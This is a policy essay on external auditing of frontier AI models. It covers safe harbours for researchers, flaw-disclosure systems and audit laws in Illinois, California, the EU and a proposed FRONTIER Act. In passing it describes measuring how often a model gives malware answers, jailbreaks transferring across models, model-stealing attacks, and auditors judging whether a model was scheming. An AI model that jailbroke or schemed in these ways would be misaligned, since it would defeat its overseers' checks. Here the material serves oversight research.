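OpenAI had added academic research to its promise after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the promise's scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting safe harbours, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

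Some companies run researcher access programmes, which give selected applicants credits or deeper access. These are useful, but some applicants never hear back, and Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. A programme that admits only people the company likes also lets the company choose who tests its systems, which is the problem uninvited research is supposed to solve.

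### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A safe harbour protects the researcher but doesn't get the flaw fixed. In 2025, a team that included several of the same people published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which combined safe harbours with a system for flaw disclosure. Stanford HAI describes its other main parts:

- a standard report form, with the details a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency;
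- rules of engagement, under which researchers do no harm to users, safeguard privacy and report responsibly;
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to the affected companies and keep a public record of known flaws and efforts to fix them.

The coordination centre is the most ambitious part. It addresses flaws shared by many systems, which are a worse problem in AI than in most software. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a flaw in a model affects every product built on it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that it wasn't clear whom a researcher should notify in such a case.

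Some of the team went on to build a reporting tool, and for this they compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The rules on what each system covered were also confusing. Google defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sent reports of harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI had separate channels for security vulnerabilities and harmful content.

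FLARE-AI is designed to connect these systems, without replacing them, through a single form with six required fields. It generates a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, databases and public bodies should receive it. Without the tool, notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the user to the authorities and doesn't accept the material.

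When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One was the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software flaws. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's experts review each report and can arrange disclosure to all affected companies. This role is close to that of the coordination centre described in the 2025 proposal. Sending reports there makes it harder for one developer to suppress them, but FLARE-AI itself doesn't oblige anyone to reply or fix anything.

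### What companies and governments have adopted

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched the clearest successor to the two proposals, a standard promise for companies to adopt called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, but these have mostly covered conventional security. A company that adopts the safe harbour agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

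HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page lists the 2025 disclosure proposal among the recommendations it follows. Under its guidelines, a company can't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. New customers get HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default, but they have to opt in to the one for AI. The launch announcement named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbour.

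CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that month that leading developers had kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selected the members of its red-teaming network and commissioned their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. It had a separate programme for safety and misuse. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asked them to coordinate the timing.

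The strongest written protection is in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation", such as lawsuits or suspensions, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), less than half the usual 90 days in the 2024 proposal.

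But the promise covers only evaluators the company has selected. The Code improves on a private invitation by requiring companies to publish their selection criteria and give enough evaluators free access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It makes an exception for models that are at least as safe as an existing one. Someone who simply opens an account gets none of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers write a safe harbour into an evaluator's contract, but this wouldn't help an uninvited researcher, who has no contract.

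### When honest research looks like abuse

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model helps with requests for malware. If the true rate is 2%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 750 requests:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753

The researcher sends these prompts from one account over a weekend, rewording many to see whether the result changes. The model refuses about 735 times and gives about 15 harmful answers. To the developer, this looks exactly like someone searching for a jailbreak.

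HackerOne defines good faith as testing to improve security or safety while taking care to avoid harm. This researcher would qualify by storing the answers securely, reporting the flaw and leaving working malware out of the paper. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop described it, is stricter and limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One harmful answer would prove that, but a safety researcher needs to know how often such answers occur, which the other 752 requests measure. The rule was written for software bugs, which somebody either can or can't exploit, so it doesn't suit a system that fails some of the time.

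Even a generous definition wouldn't help much with the suspension, since most of the evidence of good faith is in the researcher's notes and later conduct, which the developer can't see. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it blocked several biology researchers in 2026. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company couldn't tell whether they meant harm, but acted because the work was sensitive and the researchers had hidden their location and purpose. They weren't testing Claude, but the case suggests that researchers who want protection should be open about the purpose of their work.

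Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers register before testing by submitting a form with their names, account keys, institution, sensitive topics and timetable. The company would check this form before suspending a flagged account. Suppose a developer's filters flag 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to researchers. Suspending every flagged account would be correct 98% of the time but would lock out all 20 researchers. If 15 of the researchers had registered, along with 10 abusers who gave false stories, staff would need to examine only those 25 accounts closely before acting and could suspend the other 975 at once. The five unregistered researchers would have to appeal.

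One drawback of registration is that the company learns who is testing its model and on what subject, so it could make the model behave better for those accounts. A university or other trusted body could hold the registration forms instead and reveal a form only if the company flags that researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting such bodies approve researchers, but under their plan the company could still recognise the researchers' traffic by its account keys.

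The other drawback is that their criteria favour people at recognised institutions. Southen, whose suspension is the paper's main example, is listed without an affiliation. A registration system is meant to help people like Southen, so it should also accept independent researchers who can describe a credible project or find someone to vouch for them.

As a second safeguard, Longpre and colleagues want an appeals process with an impartial reviewer, published criteria and a fair deadline, such as 30 days. By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had ways to appeal but hadn't published standard deadlines, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. This is progress, since Longpre and colleagues could find no appeals process at Google or Anthropic in 2024, but users still have to appeal to the company that suspended them. CafeF's story includes unverified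 reports of a form rejection within an hour and of an account restored about 20 minutes after repeated appeals, and neither result inspires much confidence.

### Misuse and copying

Developers have good reason to fear that abusers will pose as researchers. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models between February 2024, when it began public threat reporting, and October 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse*. Longpre and colleagues answer that safe harbour protection depends on a person's conduct rather than their claim to be a researcher, so a criminal would gain no legal protection. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because an abuser who delays a suspension by a week keeps access for that week. A developer could reasonably block the most dangerous requests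 immediately, even from registered researchers, as long as it leaves the rest of the account open and reviews the decision quickly.

The other worry is that someone could train an imitation of the model on its answers. Longpre and colleagues concede that giving more people access can conflict with protecting intellectual property, and say the trade-offs need more study. The risk is small for the refusal test, because a few hundred refusals and 15 pieces of malware would be poor training data for a rival model. If the company limits queries to prevent copying, it could raise the limit for a registered project that gives a good reason.

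Research on copying models is harder to accommodate. Carlini told the 2024 workshop about attacks that steal parts of a commercial language model. Developers benefit from learning about such attacks before a competitor uses them, but a researcher who demonstrates one also obtains some of the developer's secrets. It therefore seems fair for the developer to require an agreement before such a test begins, even though this lets the developer refuse.

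## Laws that require audits and checks on the auditors

Nearly all outside audits of AI models so far have been voluntary. The U.S. state of Illinois has passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. Other governments have asked companies to describe their outside testing, regulated the auditors, or accepted promises from companies.

### The Illinois mandate

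Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires audits of companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The company must post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

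The auditor's main job is to check whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework that the company itself wrote and published. If the company promises only easy tests in that framework and runs them all, an honest auditor will report that it complied.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Some of the work will be subjective, since an auditor has to decide what counts as substantial compliance with a vague promise. Still, checking whether a company kept a promise is much easier than judging whether its model is safe. OpenAI endorsed the bill and Anthropic supported it. Both already undergo outside evaluation, so they lose little from a law that also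 requires it of their competitors.

### Six other instruments

| Instrument | Outside audit | Access | Publication | Conditions for auditors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories promise outside evaluations, with exceptions | "Appropriate" access and time | No retaliation for publishing | Expertise, information security | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
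| California SB 53 | Not required | None | Company discloses how it used outsiders | None | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not required | None | Minimum contents for reports | Registration, independence rules, optional state credential | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not required | None | Company discloses how it used outsiders | None | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
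| FRONTIER Act | Required, in two forms | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs | Company must publish a redacted report | Licences, conflict-of-interest rules | Bill in the US House |
| White House accord | Promised | None | None; reports go to a board committee | Independence, undefined | Signed; not legally binding |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, as NPR noted. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as an existing one or an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field is so small. A company could avoid the promise by looking in the wrong places or offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Since August 2026 the European Commission has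 been able to fine developers that break the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far they involved third parties. A company that involved none can comply by reporting that. Accounts conflict on whether the New York law also requires an audit. WTOP News reported that it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes Illinois' audit requirement as the first. Mondaq's account seems more likely, because New York's final text closely follows California's.

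Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains two laws about auditors that California added in September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state. Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial, business or employment interest would likely impair their objectivity. They must describe the limits of each audit and keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who can demonstrate expertise.

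Neither law requires frontier developers to hire these auditors. Their incentive is that if someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may persuade cautious companies, but a company that expects a bad report has a reason to avoid an audit, because a plaintiff could use the report against it. The registration rules also cover only audits of compliance with state law, so they probably wouldn't apply to METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which measured what the model could do.

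In an executive order of 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a state agency for advice by mid-November on placing state-credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. California has also required independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), so its legislators evidently don't object to compulsory audits in principle.

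### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a two-tier bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

A developer in the lower tier has had revenue of more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense because a well-funded company can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue.

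A developer in the upper tier, meaning one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months. This would close the gap in the Illinois law, under which a company can pass an audit by keeping weak promises.

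Both kinds of auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could let them read documents only on its premises, and could restrict note-taking in the annual audit. An IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

The bill gives auditors weaker rights over publication, with no equivalent of METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions in public. The developer would redact and publish the report, and could bind the auditor to confidentiality. But it would have to justify each redaction on one of several listed grounds, such as trade secrets or national security. An IVO would also send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold it from the department. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to rule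 on it.

The hardest part is the standard that the IVO has to apply, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Two competent teams could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten, and about the benefits as well. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements is much stronger here than in Illinois.

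Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Trahan was instead reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, and would override only weaker state laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

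### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models are to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

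The outside auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in Illinois, the company decides how they are intended to operate. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out that the signatories set no penalties and didn't settle who chooses the auditors or which standards apply. The signatories also didn't promise the auditor any particular access or the public a report.

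Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If those people published a yearly list of which companies had hired an auditor, and on what terms, the promise would be easy to check. But the administration's record on openness isn't encouraging. In August it declined to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

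The accord still has some value. Its signatories wrote that turning these steps into law may make sense, so it will be awkward for them to argue later that outside audits are unworkable.

### What a weak mandate achieved in New York City

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer can't use such software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

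impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The employer has to publish the ratios and tell candidates about the software. The law doesn't require the employer to change anything, no matter how low the ratios are.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

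In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law also gave employers with poor results a reason not to publish them. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 could publish a figure that might help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, or decide that the law didn't apply and risk a fine of $500 to $1,500. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than unpublished ones, a distortion that silent exits also cause.

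Frontier AI laws avoid some of these faults. The few companies that train the largest models can't easily deny that they do, and a $1 million fine is harder to ignore, though still small for companies of that size. But a regulator with few experts could miss violations in Illinois as easily as in New York, and a developer in Illinois will probably be able to publish a critical audit without changing its practices.

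### Registering and licensing auditors

The Comptroller re-examined the companies the city had checked and found many more problems. Somebody also has to be able to recheck the work of private auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much depends on how governments design the institutions around the audits.

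Accreditation means that a recognised body checks an auditor's competence before companies or the public rely on the auditor. It prevents firms with no relevant skill from selling certificates. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend formally evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of certification with endorsements for specialities, so a specialist in biological risk might be able to certify one part of an audit but not the company's computer security.

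California's compulsory register is a weaker check, because an auditor submits its certifications and a description of its services and procedures but doesn't have to show that its methods work. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and officials would have to find its plan and its independence adequate. They would also have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out.

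Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can remove those whose work fails. The threat of removal gives verifiers a reason to report bad news, but catastrophes are rare. If a lenient verifier has a 2% chance each year of being exposed by a failure, it has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years unpunished, and it may win more clients in the meantime. A cautious verifier might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make its reports hard to use. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would have little to fear apart from losing the licence.

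Accreditation shrinks an already tiny field of evaluators, and it gives whoever grants it power over critics. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials have distrusted evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An official who agreed with Sacks could use a licensing rule about independence to exclude the most critical evaluators.

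### Assigning auditors and repeating their work

If a public body assigns auditors, at random or by its own choice, a company can't choose a lenient one. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

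For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

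This is strong evidence that the terms of employment affect what auditors report. It doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because the researchers changed several things at once. A second team's check would also settle less in an AI audit than in a test of chimney emissions, because two careful teams can read the same transcripts and honestly disagree about whether a model was scheming.

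Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors. Only two or three organisations may be able to assess a given risk, so a company will know roughly whom to expect. A purely random draw could also send biologists to examine a training run, so the public body would have to draw from auditors with the right skills. It would also have to arrange confidentiality terms with all of them in advance.

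Repeat audits catch careless and dishonest work, but occasional spot checks work well only if each auditor does many audits. Suppose a regulator repeats a tenth of all audits, and the second team would expose a dishonest auditor in 80% of those. Each audit then carries an 8% risk of exposure. The regulator would have an 81% chance of catching the auditor within 20 audits (1 − 0.92²⁰), but only a 34% chance within five. An auditor of frontier developers may do no more than five in several years, so a regulator would have to repeat a large share of the important ones. Developers could afford this, given that Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. Skilled people are harder to find, and each additional team that sees a secret adds to the risk of a leak.

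### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. Without one, auditors might judge work they were once responsible for, or be lenient with a company they hope will hire them.

California's AB 1405 requires anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of an audit to wait 12 months before auditing it. The waiting period doesn't apply to auditors who leave to work for the audited company, though AB 1405's general ban on conflicting interests should cover an auditor who is already negotiating for a job there. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which seems right, since a future salary can influence an auditor more than a past one.

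Rules that restrict moves between AI developers and auditors reduce the field's supply of experts, who are already scarce. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI, and senior staff at the UK AI Security Institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A one-year wait between jobs would still have let them do most of their later work, but a lifetime ban would have excluded some of the people who built the field. Auditors who can't take a job at a developer for a year after an audit will also expect compensation.

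### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee auditors, similar to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after Enron's collapse. It registers accounting firms, sets standards that the government must approve, re-examines a sample of audits every year and can bar firms that fail. Unlike the other safeguards, such a board addresses the risk that auditors copy one another's poor habits until the whole profession shares them.

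The PCAOB's inspections show why auditors need to be checked. In 46% of the audits its staff inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these failures occurred at established firms working under detailed standards that the AI field lacks.

An oversight board needs money, legal powers and its own experts, whom it would have to hire from the same few hundred specialists that auditors and developers are trying to recruit. Auditors can also corrupt it. The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. A board for AI would therefore need a cooling-off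 period before its inspectors could work for the auditors they inspect.

The FRONTIER Act leaves inspection to the Commerce Department instead of creating such a board. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent enough. This would cost less than a board, but the audit office could only recommend changes.

### Should audits be compulsory?

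The best argument for keeping audits voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn from tests how a model will behave in settings other than those tested. If a law prescribed today's methods, auditors could be running obsolete tests for years, and companies would learn to pass them. Voluntary work has also improved quickly. In 2023 METR tested GPT-4 without access to the final version, and three years later it had a team inside Anthropic. A company that can end the arrangement may agree to more ambitious audits than its lawyers would accept as a permanent duty.

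Supporters of a mandate can accept most of this and still object to letting developers set the terms. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio got only four and had to narrow its assessment. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Better methods wouldn't have given SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive evaluations must be, will shift the bargaining power. A mandate would also cover developers that never volunteer for an audit, which may be the ones that most need one.

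A law can set minimum terms for access, time and publication without prescribing the tests. The FRONTIER Act sets such terms for access and publication, but not for time, and leaves methods largely to the auditors. This approach reduces the risk of obsolete tests fairly well, but it doesn't fix the shortage of auditors. A few dozen organisations can't staff a sudden wave of compulsory audits, and the unmet demand would attract firms that sell lenient audits.

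In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI makes a more hostile argument, that evaluations mainly help the companies. According to the post, evaluators were counting on laws that would require both outside audits and action after a worrying result. Without both requirements, evaluators test companies' products for free while the companies advertise the partnership. The adviser also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof from developers, who ought to show that their research won't cause a disaster, to outsiders, who are left to show that a particular model is dangerous. Readers may then take the outsiders' silence as reassurance.

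Commenters on the post replied that evaluators had helped get existing AI laws passed, and that legislators find it easier to require audits when competent auditors already exist. One compared AI regulation with American drug regulation, where companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal. On this view, evaluators are building the institutions that will later shift the burden of proof onto developers.

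The post overstates its case in saying that no relevant regulation exists, and Illinois has since enacted the first of the two laws that evaluators were counting on. The post's point about the second is still correct, since no US state makes a frontier model's release depend on the result of an outside audit. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

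Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could establish:

- How often do auditors miss a dangerous fault? Developers could plant faults in test models and see how many an outside team finds. If auditors miss most of them, compulsory audits would give many unsafe systems a clean report. If they find most, there is little reason to wait for better methods.
- Do developers punish unwelcome findings? The public record contains too few harsh verdicts to tell. A register of every request for access, with the developer's answer, would show whether critical evaluators get less access the next time.
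- Do audits change what companies do? Anthropic has corrected a risk report after METR's questions, and developers have fixed flaws that government testers found. But the ControlAI adviser knew of no model that an external evaluation had blocked or delayed, and a single clear case would weaken the argument considerably.
- Does a favourable audit make people complacent? One commenter thought that telling non-experts a model can't yet cause a catastrophe leads them to underrate later ones. An experiment could show a real audit summary to half of a group of legislative staff and then ask the whole group how urgently they think AI needs regulation.
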